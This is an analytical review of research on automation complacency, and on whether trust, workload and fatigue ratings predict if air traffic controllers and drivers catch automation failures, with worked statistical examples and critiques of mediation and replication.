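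Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias, which earlier research had treated mainly as a faulty shortcut in decision-making, also depends on attention, as complacency does. For example, a busy air traffic controller may not look at two aircraft because the software hasn't flagged them, or may accept a recommended turn without looking at the aircraft it affects. In both cases, the controller has given too little attention to the traffic.

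In their model, both problems arise from a changing interaction among the person, the situation and the automation. Controllers may differ in how readily they trust machines, the traffic determines how much else needs attention, and the software's record affects whether checking it seems worthwhile. Experience offers limited protection, which is unsurprising since all three factors contribute. Complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

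Research on driving also suggests that the effect depends on where people direct their attention. The 2014 review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* found that drivers using either kind of automation have worse situation awareness than in manual driving if they turn to non-driving tasks. Adaptive cruise control manages only speed and distance, so the driver must still attend to the road. A highly automated car gives the driver much more opportunity to look away, as when drivers watched YouTube in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator.

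In the complacency experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the joystick or fuel tasks. This is awkward for the explanation that people with variable automation detected more failures because they paid the gauges more attention, since we would then expect them to do worse at something else. Glancing at the gauges may hardly affect these tasks, or people may have timed their glances well. With 24 participants, the study could also have missed a small drop in performance.

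### When is it reasonable not to look?

We can't identify complacency without knowing how much checking the situation calls for. Neville Moray, who worked on the pasteurisation experiments, objected that researchers often inferred complacency from missed failures alone. Someone who divides attention perfectly among several tasks will still miss things, and if a system rarely fails, checking it rarely may be the best strategy.

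Suppose the conflict software silently freezes once every 100 hours on average. Each check takes the controller's attention from other aircraft, at a cost of 1 point. Each minute that a freeze goes unnoticed costs 50 points. If the controller checks every *T* minutes, a freeze lasts *T*/2 minutes on average before they find it. The expected cost per hour is therefore:

60/*T* + (1/100) × 50 × *T*/2 = 60/*T* + 0.25*T*

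| Time between checks | Cost of checking per hour | Cost of unnoticed freezes per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 | 1.25 | 13.25 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 3.75 | 7.75 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 15 | 16 |

The best interval is about 15 and a half minutes. A controller who checked every five minutes would monitor the software more closely but do a worse job overall. The best interval would double to about 31 minutes if the software froze only once every 400 hours, or if heavier traffic quadrupled the points lost on each check. If an unnoticed freeze lost the controller 5,000 points a minute because it put lives at risk, the best interval would fall to about a minute and a half.

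Suppose that some faults last only five minutes before the software recovers. A controller who checks every 15 minutes will catch a third of them. Researchers who saw only that detection rate might call the controller complacent, even though the checking schedule was close to the best one under these conditions.

The same problem affects the complacency experiment. The malfunctions lasted at most ten seconds, so someone who looked at the gauges every 20 seconds could catch no more than about half of them. Unnoticed malfunctions also corrected themselves, and the experimenters had told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks. These conditions make it hard to say how often participants should have looked. Still, if people with variable automation did catch more failures without doing worse on their other tasks, those with constant automation could have done better, and Moray's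 objection does not fully excuse them.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to the ways people divide their attention in a multi-task simulation. In this model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. When the researchers applied it to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model's best strategy. This supports the charge of complacency, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse as they got used to reliable automation.

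To show that a controller is complacent, an investigator would therefore need a record of where the controller looked and an estimate of how much time each look took from other tasks. Accident reports seldom contain that estimate. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. In the invented example, if the centre wants controllers to catch five-minute faults, it has to give them time to check more often or software that alerts them when it has frozen.

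## Why are these variables treated as outcomes, and what would show that they are predictors?

To learn whether trust, workload or complacency makes operators miss automation failures, researchers have to measure it before the failure. Most experiments measure it afterwards because they are designed to test how a change in the automation or the task affects the operator.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a typical experiment. The experimenters varied how reliable an automated adviser was and how much it revealed about the basis for its advice. Participants trusted the more reliable adviser more, by over one standard deviation, but transparency had no significant effect on trust. Transparency lowered workload by about a third of a standard deviation, and reliability had no significant effect on workload. Designers can use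 these results to choose what to improve, but the results don't show whether participants who trusted the adviser more were worse at handling its bad advice.

Researchers have good reasons to treat these variables as outcomes. Experimenters can randomly assign people to a reliable or an unreliable aid and attribute later differences to the aid, but they can't assign people to trust it. Failures also have to be fairly rare for the automation to seem trustworthy, so each participant provides data on only a few. Repeatedly stopping the task to ask about trust may also prompt people to check the automation more.

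### Ratings taken too late

Suppose two controllers both rate their trust in the conflict-detection software at 7 out of 10 when it misses a conflict. One notices the conflict, turns an aircraft, and lowers the rating to 5 because the software failed. The other is busy elsewhere in the sector, never sees that the two aircraft came too close, and still rates it 7. An experimenter who measures trust only after the failure will find that the controller who missed it trusts the software more, although both trusted it equally when the failure occurred.

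The bias can also run the other way. If an alarm sounds once the aircraft are too close, the second controller learns that the software has failed, with worse consequences, and may lower their trust rating to 3. Low trust would then be associated with missing the failure. Workload ratings have the same problem, because a controller who has just separated two aircraft with seconds to spare will probably report a heavy workload even if the preceding hour was quiet.

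Correlations between trust and dependence can be just as ambiguous. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who rated their trust higher also complied more with the aid (*r* = .59 in one condition and .67 in the other), a much stronger correlation than Patton's average of .15. People who complied more also manoeuvred more safely. Trust may have led people to comply, or they may have come to trust the aid because complying brought good results. The correlation fits both explanations unless people rated their trust before they complied.

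*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* shows how to collect ratings before the automation fails. The researchers paused an air traffic control simulation every three minutes and asked 204 participants to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The automation failed six times, on average 2 minutes 58 seconds after a pause. This spacing ensured that participants gave their ratings before the conflicting aircraft appeared. Only a fifth of the pauses preceded a failure, so a pause gave little warning. The researchers averaged the last two ratings before each failure.

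Collecting ratings before a failure rules out that failure as their cause, but earlier failures may still have influenced them. By the third failure, a participant's trust may reflect how the first two went, and someone who handled those badly may handle the third badly for the same reasons.

### Explaining a miss by renaming it

A predictor must also be distinct from the behaviour it predicts. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that human factors research often breaks this rule, with complacency as their main example. If an investigator attributes a controller's missed conflict to complacency, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed conflict, the investigator has renamed the miss and presented it as a cause. The same problem arises when the missed conflict is the only evidence that the controller lost situation awareness.

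Dekker and Hollnagel call such explanations folk models and criticize them on three grounds. The models substitute one label for another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts. No observation can prove them false. And people readily apply them to situations they were never meant to describe. Dekker and Hollnagel propose that researchers focus less on uncertain, inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance.

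In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, workload and trust. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, supplemented by computational models. They also argued that the three are distinct from performance and that claims about them can be shown to be false. The three do not include complacency, the main example in 2004.

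The charge applies to some measures of a concept and not to others, so both sides are partly right. A useful test is whether the measure could have come out differently given the same failure. If a researcher pauses a simulation and asks a controller for the heights of six aircraft, the controller may answer well and still miss the next conflict, so the measure passes. Inferring lost awareness from the missed conflict fails the test, and this was a weakness in some of the evidence for the lumberjack effect. Questions can also be too similar to the task. Asking "Are any two aircraft on course to conflict?" makes the controller do the detection that the researcher wants to predict.

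Ratings of trust and workload can be tested as predictors of a failure if operators give them before it happens. Interviews after an accident can't be used this way, because the controller already knows what happened. Eye-tracking records from the minutes before a failure can be used to measure checking, but to call the result complacency, a researcher also needs a standard for how much checking the situation required.

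The criticism that these ideas can't be proved false looks weakest for trust, because several experiments have tested whether trust explains how people respond to alarms, and in some of them, described below, it did not. The criticism that the ideas are overgeneralised is harder to answer, because better measurement in a laboratory doesn't show that a result holds in a control room.

Passing the test shows little on its own, because even an irrelevant variable such as a controller's shoe size would pass. Dekker and Hollnagel's alternative, studying performance directly, may also be enough for forecasting. If the time between a controller's glances at the traffic predicts missed conflicts, a supervisor can use it without a theory of the controller's mind. But explaining why the glances have become less frequent will still require ideas such as trust and workload.

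#### When dependence stands in for trust

Researchers' reasoning can become circular in a similar way when they use dependence to measure trust. Ebinger and colleagues note that some authors call reliance "trust behavior", and Patton and Wickens observe that researchers have sometimes conflated trust with dependence.

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* calls both compliance and reliance "trust behaviors". It scores reliance as the share of bags a screener passes when the aid reports no target. Suppose the aid reports no target in 100 bags, ten of which contain a knife. A screener who passes all 100 scores 100% but misses every knife, while one who finds all ten knives can score at most 90%. Because each missed knife raises the score, a finding that screeners with more "trust" miss more knives would partly result from how the score is calculated. The study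 also measured trust with a 12-item questionnaire, which avoids this problem.

### Does the rating add anything?

A supervisor who knows the software's reliability and the number of aircraft in the sector already has some basis for predicting what a controller will do. A trust or workload rating is useful to that supervisor only if it improves the prediction.

An experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, shows how a rating might fall short. The 56 participants ran part of a simulated chemical plant, ordering chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. They had no other way to tell whether a container needed repair. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were genuine. After a practice block, participants estimated how often the alarms were right. They gave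 the trust ratings used in the analysis before the block in which the researchers counted their responses.

| Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Perceived reliability and response rate | .65 |
| Trust and response rate | .35 |
| Perceived reliability and trust | .30 |

Trust alone accounts for 12% of the variation in how often people responded to alarms, and perceived reliability alone accounts for 42%. We can calculate from the three correlations that the two together account for about 45%, so trust adds less than three percentage points beyond perceived reliability. A sample of 56 people is too small to distinguish that contribution from zero or to rule out a modest one.

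The scoring helps to explain the result. Participants gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one. Ignoring the time a repair took, responding to alarms gained points on average if more than half of them were genuine, whatever participants felt about the system. Response rates rose sharply between the 50% and 70% groups, and exceeded 90% in the two most reliable groups.

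Trust, by contrast, was lowest when half of the alarms were genuine and somewhat higher when only 10% were. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the trust ratings mainly reflected predictability. An alarm that is wrong nine times in ten is quite predictable, and people should ignore it. If trust can be fairly high for alarms people should ignore and high for alarms they should obey, it will not predict their responses well. Trust may matter more for controllers, who can usually check an alert against the traffic, because it could affect whether they check.

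### Predictors that are not causes

Suppose controllers who slept badly give the software lower trust ratings because they are irritable, and also miss more conflicts because they are tired. A supervisor could then use a low rating as a warning that a controller may miss conflicts. But telling controllers about the software's excellent record would not help them catch conflicts, even if it raised their ratings.

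A cause can also be useless as an extra predictor. If a controller's trust depended only on the software's reliability, reliability might affect dependence entirely through trust. But a supervisor who already knew the reliability could not predict dependence any better by adding a trust rating. The test of added value is therefore suited to forecasting behaviour. Explaining how reliability affects behaviour requires a different analysis, for which researchers usually use mediation.

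#### The two paths of mediation

A mediation analysis asks whether one variable affects another by way of a third. Here the first path runs from reliability to trust, and the second from trust to dependence. Leaving out random error, the simplest version has two equations:

*T* = *i* + *aR*

*D* = *j* + *c*′*R* + *bT*

*R* is reliability, *T* is trust, *D* is dependence, and *i* and *j* are constants. Path *a* is how much trust changes with reliability, and path *b* is how much dependence changes with trust among people whose automation is equally reliable. Their product, *ab*, is the indirect effect, and *c*′ is the effect reliability has by other routes.

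Suppose a more reliable version of the conflict software raises trust by 2 points, and each point of trust goes with 5 percentage points more compliance when reliability is held constant. The indirect effect through trust is then 10 percentage points. If compliance rises by 16 percentage points in total, the other 6 come from effects of reliability that don't involve trust.

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017), Chancey, Bliss, Yamani and Handley used this approach to test their proposal that trust matters when operators face a salient choice and some risk. Eighty-eight people did a flight task while a signalling system needed occasional attention. Each participant used the system at both 90% and 60% reliability. Its errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. Half were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group. All rated their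 trust on Lee and See's three bases: performance, process and purpose.

False alarms affected compliance but not reliance, and misses affected reliance but not compliance, a clearer separation than Dixon and colleagues had found. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but a Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that it did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance. The researchers therefore rejected the idea that compliance and reliance reflect two types of trust, one in alerts and one in silence. If they are right, training to raise trust could change how people respond to a system's alerts but do little for people whose system tends to miss things.

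When the researchers looked at the three bases of trust separately, they found mediation only in the high-risk group. In that group, trust in the system's purpose mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, and trust in its process mediated an effect on reliance, even though false alarms had no overall effect on reliance. Two opposing effects may have cancelled out. False alarms may lower trust and so make people rely less on the system, but they may also make silence more reassuring, because a system that sounds at almost anything seldom stays silent when there is danger. Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), adds that the three bases mediated the effects of false alarms in sequence, starting with performance.

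#### Why the second path is weaker

The experimenters set the reliability of the signalling system, so they could reasonably say that reliability changed trust. Because they did not set trust itself, the second path rests on a comparison between people who happened to trust the system more and people who happened to trust it less, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A mediation analysis can find a significant indirect effect of false alarms on compliance through trust even if trust has no effect on compliance. This can happen if the number of false alarms a person notices affects both. Of two people using the same system, one who notices twelve false alarms would then rate it as less trustworthy and comply with it less than one who notices four. An analysis that leaves out this count will attribute the difference in compliance to trust. Since people also notice more false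 alarms when the system produces more, the analysis can then find an indirect effect through trust. Wiczorek and Manzey's results fit this possibility, because trust added little once the analysis included people's beliefs about the alarms.

Measuring trust earlier solves only part of the problem. *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response Behaviors*, a study of 44 people doing a similar flight task, measured trust halfway through the session so that nothing in the second half could have affected the ratings. Trust partly mediated the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system, but not on how fast they reacted. However, noticing many false alarms in the first half could still have both lowered people's trust and made them less inclined to agree with the system in the second half.

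To show that trust affects dependence, an experimenter would have to change trust without changing the automation or what people observe of it. Even if the experiment showed that trust raises compliance, it would leave open whether trust helps or harms error management when the software fails, because a controller who complies more will do better when the advice is right and worse when it is wrong.

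### Comparing people, or comparing a person with themselves

As with trust and dependence, a comparison between people can hide what happens when one person's trust changes. In the invented data below, three controllers each work three shifts. They rate their trust in the conflict software before each shift, and the centre records the share of the software's missed conflicts that they catch.

| | First shift | Second shift | Third shift | Average |
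|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | Trust 3, caught 70% | Trust 4, caught 75% | Trust 5, caught 80% | Trust 4, caught 75% |
| Controller B | Trust 5, caught 55% | Trust 6, caught 60% | Trust 7, caught 65% | Trust 6, caught 60% |
| Controller C | Trust 7, caught 40% | Trust 8, caught 45% | Trust 9, caught 50% | Trust 8, caught 45% |

In the table, controllers with higher average trust catch a smaller share of conflicts, by 7.5 percentage points for each point of trust. But each controller catches 5 percentage points more for each point their own trust rises. If we treated the nine shifts as nine separate people, we would get a correlation of −.71 and conclude that trust is harmful, although no controller did worse on a shift when they trusted the software more.

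Such a pattern could easily arise. People who generally trust machines may check them less, which would produce the difference between controllers. A single controller's trust may rise on days when traffic is orderly and the software's decisions are easy to follow. On those days, a conflict the software misses is also easier to notice.

Researchers can estimate both effects at once by splitting each rating into the person's average and the departure from it. If *M* is a controller's average trust and *T* is their trust on a given shift, this equation reproduces every percentage in the table:

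Share caught = 105 − 7.5*M* + 5(*T* − *M*)

Which effect matters depends on the decision. A manager choosing who should supervise the software needs to compare controllers with each other, while a supervisor deciding when someone needs a break needs to compare that person with their usual state. Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences between them, such as a habit of giving high ratings, but not the influence of things that change over time. In the table, trust and performance both rise from the first shift to the third, so practice alone could explain the within-person effect.

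### Finding it twice

When a study tests many relationships, at least one is likely to look significant by chance. The return-to-manual experiment tested four states as predictors of accuracy and response time, both between and within people, which makes sixteen relationships before counting interactions. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

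The researchers guarded against this by drawing hypotheses from an earlier experiment, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), and repeating its automated condition with the same number of participants, 102. The results did not match well. Rising trust was associated with slower responses in the first experiment and with more resolved conflicts in the second. These are different measures, and a person can respond later and still be in time. But a centre that had used the first result to flag controllers whose trust was rising might have flagged some who, according to the second result, were more likely than usual to catch the software's next miss.

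## Do trust, workload and fatigue predict who catches an automation error?

The best evidence so far comes from *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, in which students separated simulated aircraft with the help of imperfect software. Students caught fewer of the conflicts that the software missed when their ratings of workload or fatigue had risen, and more when their ratings of trust had risen. These ratings were much less useful for predicting which students would catch more conflicts than others.

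### Six missed conflicts

The 204 participants were undergraduates at the University of Western Australia, with an average age of 21. They practised resolving conflicts by hand for half an hour, then worked through three half-hour scenarios with software. They usually had about eight aircraft to manage, accepting them into the sector, handing them off as they left, and watching for pairs that would come too close.

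Half the participants had software with a higher degree of automation, which resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. The other half had software that only highlighted pairs flying toward the same point at the same height. Some of those pairs would pass safely, so participants had to judge each one. Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. If a participant also missed one of the six, an alarm sounded once the aircraft were too close.

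People with the more automated version took about 12 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, which fits the lumberjack effect, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. They also trusted their software almost a standard deviation more.

The researchers then tested whether people's ratings of their trust, workload and fatigue predicted whether they would catch an automation error. They compared each person's ratings before a failure with that person's own average, and each person's average with everyone else's.

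| Rating | One point above the person's own average | Average one point above other people's |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 1.75 times less likely to catch the conflict | No significant effect |
| Fatigue | 1.40 times less likely | 1.13 times less likely |
| Trust | 1.36 times more likely | No significant effect |
| Task engagement | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Across the two groups together, none of the four ratings predicted how quickly people resolved the conflicts they caught.

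### How large are these effects?

The multipliers, including the one in "1.75 times less likely", are almost certainly odds ratios, because they come from a logistic regression, which models odds. The odds of a catch are the chance of catching the conflict divided by the chance of missing it. If a one-point rise in trust multiplied the chance itself by 1.36, someone who usually caught 80% of the conflicts the automation missed would catch 109% of them, which is impossible.

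A catch rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Dividing 4 by 1.75 gives odds of about 2.3 to 1, or a catch rate of 70%. The table converts all three within-person results from two example starting points.

| One-point rise in | From 80% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 70% | 36% |
| Fatigue | 74% | 42% |
| Trust | 84% | 58% |

These effects are large enough to matter in a control room, but they only modestly predict who will catch an automation error. A controller whose workload rating rises from 5 to 6 still catches seven in ten of the conflicts the automation misses.

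We can't add the effects together, because the researchers modelled the ratings one at a time. If workload and fatigue both rise by a point, dividing the odds by both multipliers takes the catch rate from 80% to 62%. But people who reported more workload also tended to report more fatigue, so this calculation probably counts part of the same effect twice. The trust result could overlap with the others too. If people trust the software less when they are overloaded, some of the apparent effect of trust is an effect of workload.

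The models also left out how much time had passed and which of the six conflicts the software had missed. If one of the six came up in unusually heavy traffic, nearly everyone would have rated their workload higher just beforehand and found that conflict harder to see. Workload ratings would then predict people's misses, but a supervisor could get the same warning by counting the aircraft.

The accuracy score is also limited because it counts only catches. Someone who intervenes whenever a pair looks doubtful will catch more missed conflicts and raise more false alarms. The ratings may therefore predict both how readily people intervene and how well they tell dangerous pairs from safe ones. To separate the two, the researchers would need to relate the ratings to false alarms as well.

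### Does the kind of automation matter?

When the researchers analysed the two groups separately, most of the effects appeared in the group whose software only highlighted aircraft. In that group, a one-point rise in workload divided the odds of catching the error by 2.02 and slowed responses by nearly six seconds. The same rise in fatigue divided the odds by 1.71, and in trust multiplied them by 1.54. In the group whose software resolved conflicts itself, only workload had a significant within-person effect, dividing the odds by 1.51.

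A model that let the effects differ between the groups predicted performance no better than one that assumed they were the same, so the experiment doesn't establish that rising trust helps only when the automation does less. As with the younger and older adults in McBride, Rogers and Fisk's experiments, a significant result in one group doesn't establish a difference between groups. A real difference could have gone undetected, since each group provided at most six results per person. Workload is the most dependable of the three predictors within this experiment, because its relationship with performance had the same direction in both groups.

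### When a person misses, and which person misses

About 63% of the variation in catches was within people, and the researchers suggest that changes in operator state could predict it. That figure is an upper limit, because catching a particular conflict is a yes-or-no outcome, and part of the variation in such outcomes is chance that no rating could predict.

The remaining 37% consists of large, stable differences between people. If the percentages were calculated in the usual way for logistic regression, someone one standard deviation better than average has about four times the average person's odds of catching a missed conflict. If the average person catches 80% of missed conflicts, this person catches 94%, and someone one standard deviation below average catches 50%.

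The ratings explain little of that gap. Average trust, workload and engagement did not predict how many errors people caught across the whole sample. A person whose average fatigue was one point higher than other people's would catch about 78% of errors instead of 80%. So a manager deciding who should supervise the software would learn little from asking who trusts it most. Skill at finding conflicts by hand is a more obvious thing to test.

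Even the small result for average fatigue isn't strictly a forecast, because each person's average covered all 30 of their ratings, including those they gave after failures, and missing several conflicts may itself be tiring. The within-person results have a milder version of this problem. The researchers collected each rating before the failure but compared it with the person's average for the whole session, which nobody could know until the session ended. A supervisor making predictions during a shift would have to use the controller's average from earlier shifts.

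### The result that did not repeat

*Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* had reported a quite different result in 2022. Its 102 participants used the software that resolves conflicts itself. Only participants whose average trust was at or above the sample's took longer to resolve the conflicts the software missed when their trust rose above their own average. For people with high average trust, each one-point rise added almost ten seconds, which is about a tenth of the time available to a controller who has 100 seconds to act.

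Rising fatigue made people about five seconds faster, but only if they were usually less tired than others. Workload had no effect.

The trust and fatigue results did not replicate in 2025 among students from the same university who used the same software. Workload did predict who caught an automation error in 2025, although it had predicted nothing in 2022.

Before the 2025 session, participants had spent an hour judging whether 560 pairs of aircraft would conflict, and they reported more fatigue and workload than the 2022 participants did. If rising fatigue helps only people who are fresh, that benefit would be less likely to appear in a more tired sample. The heavier workload might also have made the effect of workload easier to detect. However, the two samples caught about the same share of the conflicts the automation missed, at about the same speed, so the researchers doubted that the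 extra hour explained why the results differed.

Chance alone may explain it. The 2022 findings were interactions, in which the effect of a change depended on the person's average, and researchers need much more data to estimate an interaction than a simple effect. Response times also provide less data than catches, because an unresolved conflict has no response time.

That gap in the data can make response times misleading. Suppose a controller resolves two conflicts that the automation missed, in 20 and 30 seconds, and never notices a third. The average response time is 25 seconds. On another day, the same controller resolves the first two just as fast and the third after 70 seconds. The average rises to 40 seconds, even though the controller caught all three conflicts. Rising trust could therefore go with both slower responses and more catches, though neither experiment shows that it did.

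In the 2025 paper, the researchers called their earlier trust result counterintuitive in retrospect. This seems a little harsh, because research on complacency would lead us to expect slower responses when people trust automation more. Failing to find the effect in a second sample of 102 also doesn't show that it is zero. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 experiment yet, and the researchers want to see the effects tested with experts and more realistic simulators.

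### Trust when failures are rare

Both experiments used software that failed about every 15 minutes, so anyone who had worked with it for a while knew it made mistakes. Real automation is usually much more reliable, and trust might do more harm when operators have little reason to expect a failure.

In two experiments in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring displays for failures. In the second experiment, they also had to detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of automation reliability severely impaired monitoring, and with highly reliable systems, monitoring got worse as people gained experience. People who said they trusted automation more also monitored it less well.

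*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), which appears to report the same experiments, describes the trust result more cautiously. As the system became more reliable, trust rose and monitoring got worse. Reliability could have caused both changes without trust affecting monitoring.

Suppose one group of controllers uses software that misses one conflict in ten. They rate their trust in it at 6 and catch 70% of its misses. A second group uses software that misses one in a thousand, and they rate their trust at 9 and catch 40%. If we pool the two groups, trust is a good predictor of who catches a miss. Yet within each group, controllers with more trust may catch just as many as those with less.

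Single failures are also hard to study because each participant provides only one data point, a catch or a miss. Experiments therefore produce less data about failures the more closely they resemble a control room where the software hardly ever fails.

#### Why trust may predict so little

Even if trust mattered, we would expect it to predict detection only weakly, because its average correlation with monitoring in Patton's review was only −.14 and someone who monitors well can still miss a failure. This fits the work by Merritt and colleagues cited in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*.

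If trust affected catches only through monitoring, and monitoring correlated at .5 with catches, then trust would correlate at −.07 with catches (−.14 × .5) and account for about half of 1% of the variation in them. A researcher would need roughly 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, far more than any of these experiments had.

Asking people about their attitudes to monitoring may predict complacency better than asking about trust. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) gave 475 people online a new questionnaire about using and checking automation when busy. Attitudes to monitoring correlated at −.42 with complacency and predicted it better than the study's other measures, including general trust in machines, could on their own.

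But the measure of complacency was hypothetical, since respondents read about situations and said how often they would check the automation. Someone who has just said that checking is important will probably also say they would check often. The researchers recommended using eye tracking to measure what people actually do. Until someone does that, the correlation is weak evidence about who will catch a real failure.

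### A day without sleep

Students who feel tired after two or three hours differ from people who have been awake all night. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 military personnel who stayed awake for more than 24 hours, all formally trained to find threats on the sea floor. They searched sonar images in four sessions. They had no help in the one session when they were alert, and in the other three they used software that highlighted possible targets. The software missed targets and gave false alarms, and its behaviour did not change between sessions.

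With the software's help, people's detection accuracy stayed stable as they became more tired. Their trust in the software fell, even though the software had not changed. Their confidence in their own answers also became a worse predictor of whether those answers were right.

Falling trust was not a sign of worse detection here. The result also raises a problem for any forecast based on ratings, because tired operators may become worse at judging their own state just when a supervisor needs to know it.

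People never worked without the software when they were tired, so the experiment doesn't show that the software protected them from the effects of fatigue. It also doesn't settle why trust fell, since three sessions of false alarms might have lowered trust even in people who had slept well. Accuracy was measured across all targets, not just those the software missed, so these results are compatible with the students' lower catch rates when fatigue rose.

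### Drivers taking back control

Many driving studies examine what happens before a person takes over from automation. In most of them, the car alerts the driver to take over. This makes the driver's job easier than that of the controller whose software silently misses a conflict, because the car has already detected the problem.

*Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of drivers' eyes from the five seconds before a request to take over driving. The drivers were watching videos or reading news and sending messages while a simulated car drove itself. The researchers combined pupil size with the duration of fixations, when the eyes rest on something, and of saccades, the quick movements between them, into a score that they treated as a sign of situation awareness. The score was associated with how soon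 drivers pressed a button to take over, and the best computer model sorted reaction times into the right class 82% of the time.

The researchers analysed 108 trials from 27 drivers and set aside 20% of them to test the model, so the 82% accuracy seems to mean 18 correct answers out of 22. With so few test trials, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 93%. The researchers also appear to have divided the trials at random without keeping each driver's trials together. The model could then have been trained and tested on trials from the same driver, which would make it look more accurate than it would be with a new driver. Even so, testing a model on trials it wasn't trained on is a stricter check than those used in the air traffic control experiments.

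The eye measures were taken before the takeover request, so they could serve as predictors. *Highly automated driving* instead tested situation awareness immediately after the drive, by asking drivers which vehicles they had seen when the car requested a takeover. It counted a takeover as successful if the driver hit nothing. A driver who has just hit a car has a good reason to remember where it was, so the score is not a clean measure of what drivers knew beforehand.

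Wan and colleagues' score also measures awareness only indirectly. *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers’ Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness* gives some support for the general approach, citing findings that drivers with better awareness look at the driving scene for longer and spread their gaze more widely. But the score includes pupil area, which also changes with mental effort and which Wan and colleagues use as a sign of visual workload. The score may therefore be predicting reaction time partly from workload.

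#### How much does the situation matter?

The hazard a driver faces may affect a takeover more than the driver's state does. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had each driver take over control in a simulator when facing either a pedestrian or a crash. Drivers had either no other task, a conversation or a memory task. The hazard was the main influence on how they took over. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for pedestrians, and faster and steadier ones for crashes. The extra tasks had smaller effects on control of the car. Results from measures of the drivers' internal state, including heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity, were less consistent.

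Wan and colleagues found no significant effect of the situation, but they compared a takeover on an open road with one before a motorway exit, and neither required the driver to avoid anything. They also recorded only when drivers pressed the button. Azimi and colleagues also measured the manoeuvre that followed, which depends much more on what is in front of the car.

Other figures support the idea that the situation matters. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that takeover time varied greatly across drivers and conditions. In one experiment they include, Körber and colleagues tested the effects of traffic density and phone calls. Young drivers who were not on a call took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Those on a call took 2.76 and 3.66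 seconds. Dense traffic added about 0.9 seconds, while the call added less than 0.2 seconds.

Drivers' own view of the situation may still help predict how they respond. Azimi and colleagues cite research in which drivers took longer to take over when they felt they had less spare capacity, a judgement that combines how demanding the task seems with how able the driver feels. This resembles the workload result in air traffic control, though responding slowly to a request to take over is different from failing to notice an automation error.

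*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the controller's problem, with an experiment in which the steering failed without warning. Drivers' response times and corrections depended on the severity of the failure and on their cognitive load, the mental demand on them. The researchers used these results to model response times, allowing for variation between drivers and within each driver. The model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

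A severe steering failure is easier to notice because the car soon moves the wrong way. A failure of the conflict software gives no such sign, and two aircraft on course to collide can look orderly for several minutes. We should therefore be careful about using drivers' response times to estimate how long a controller will take to respond.

### Detection, explanation and correction

Most of these studies are about detection. In the air traffic control experiments, a participant who noticed a conflict the automation had missed clicked on the two aircraft, and the program moved one of them up by 1,000 feet. The participant did not have to choose which aircraft to turn, check that the turn was safe or negotiate with a pilot, so resolving a conflict mostly meant detecting it. Workload may have a larger effect when the correction itself takes thought, but these experiments can't show whether it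 does.

Driving studies cover correction better, because a driver has to steer or brake and researchers can measure how well. They are less informative about detection when the car requests the takeover. A prompt response to that request doesn't guarantee a good correction. In Wan and colleagues' study, drivers could press the button quickly and still know little about what was around them.

Participants in these studies did not have to work out why the software had missed a conflict or whether it was likely to miss another. The pilots in Nikolic and Sarter's study seldom diagnosed disturbances, so it would be valuable to predict who will. Trust might also have a different effect on diagnosis. A controller who trusts the software may correct a miss and carry on, assuming it was a one-off, while a more doubtful colleague also checks whether the software has the wrong height for one of the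 aircraft. Both would score equally well in an experiment that counted only resolved conflicts.

### When does more trust help?

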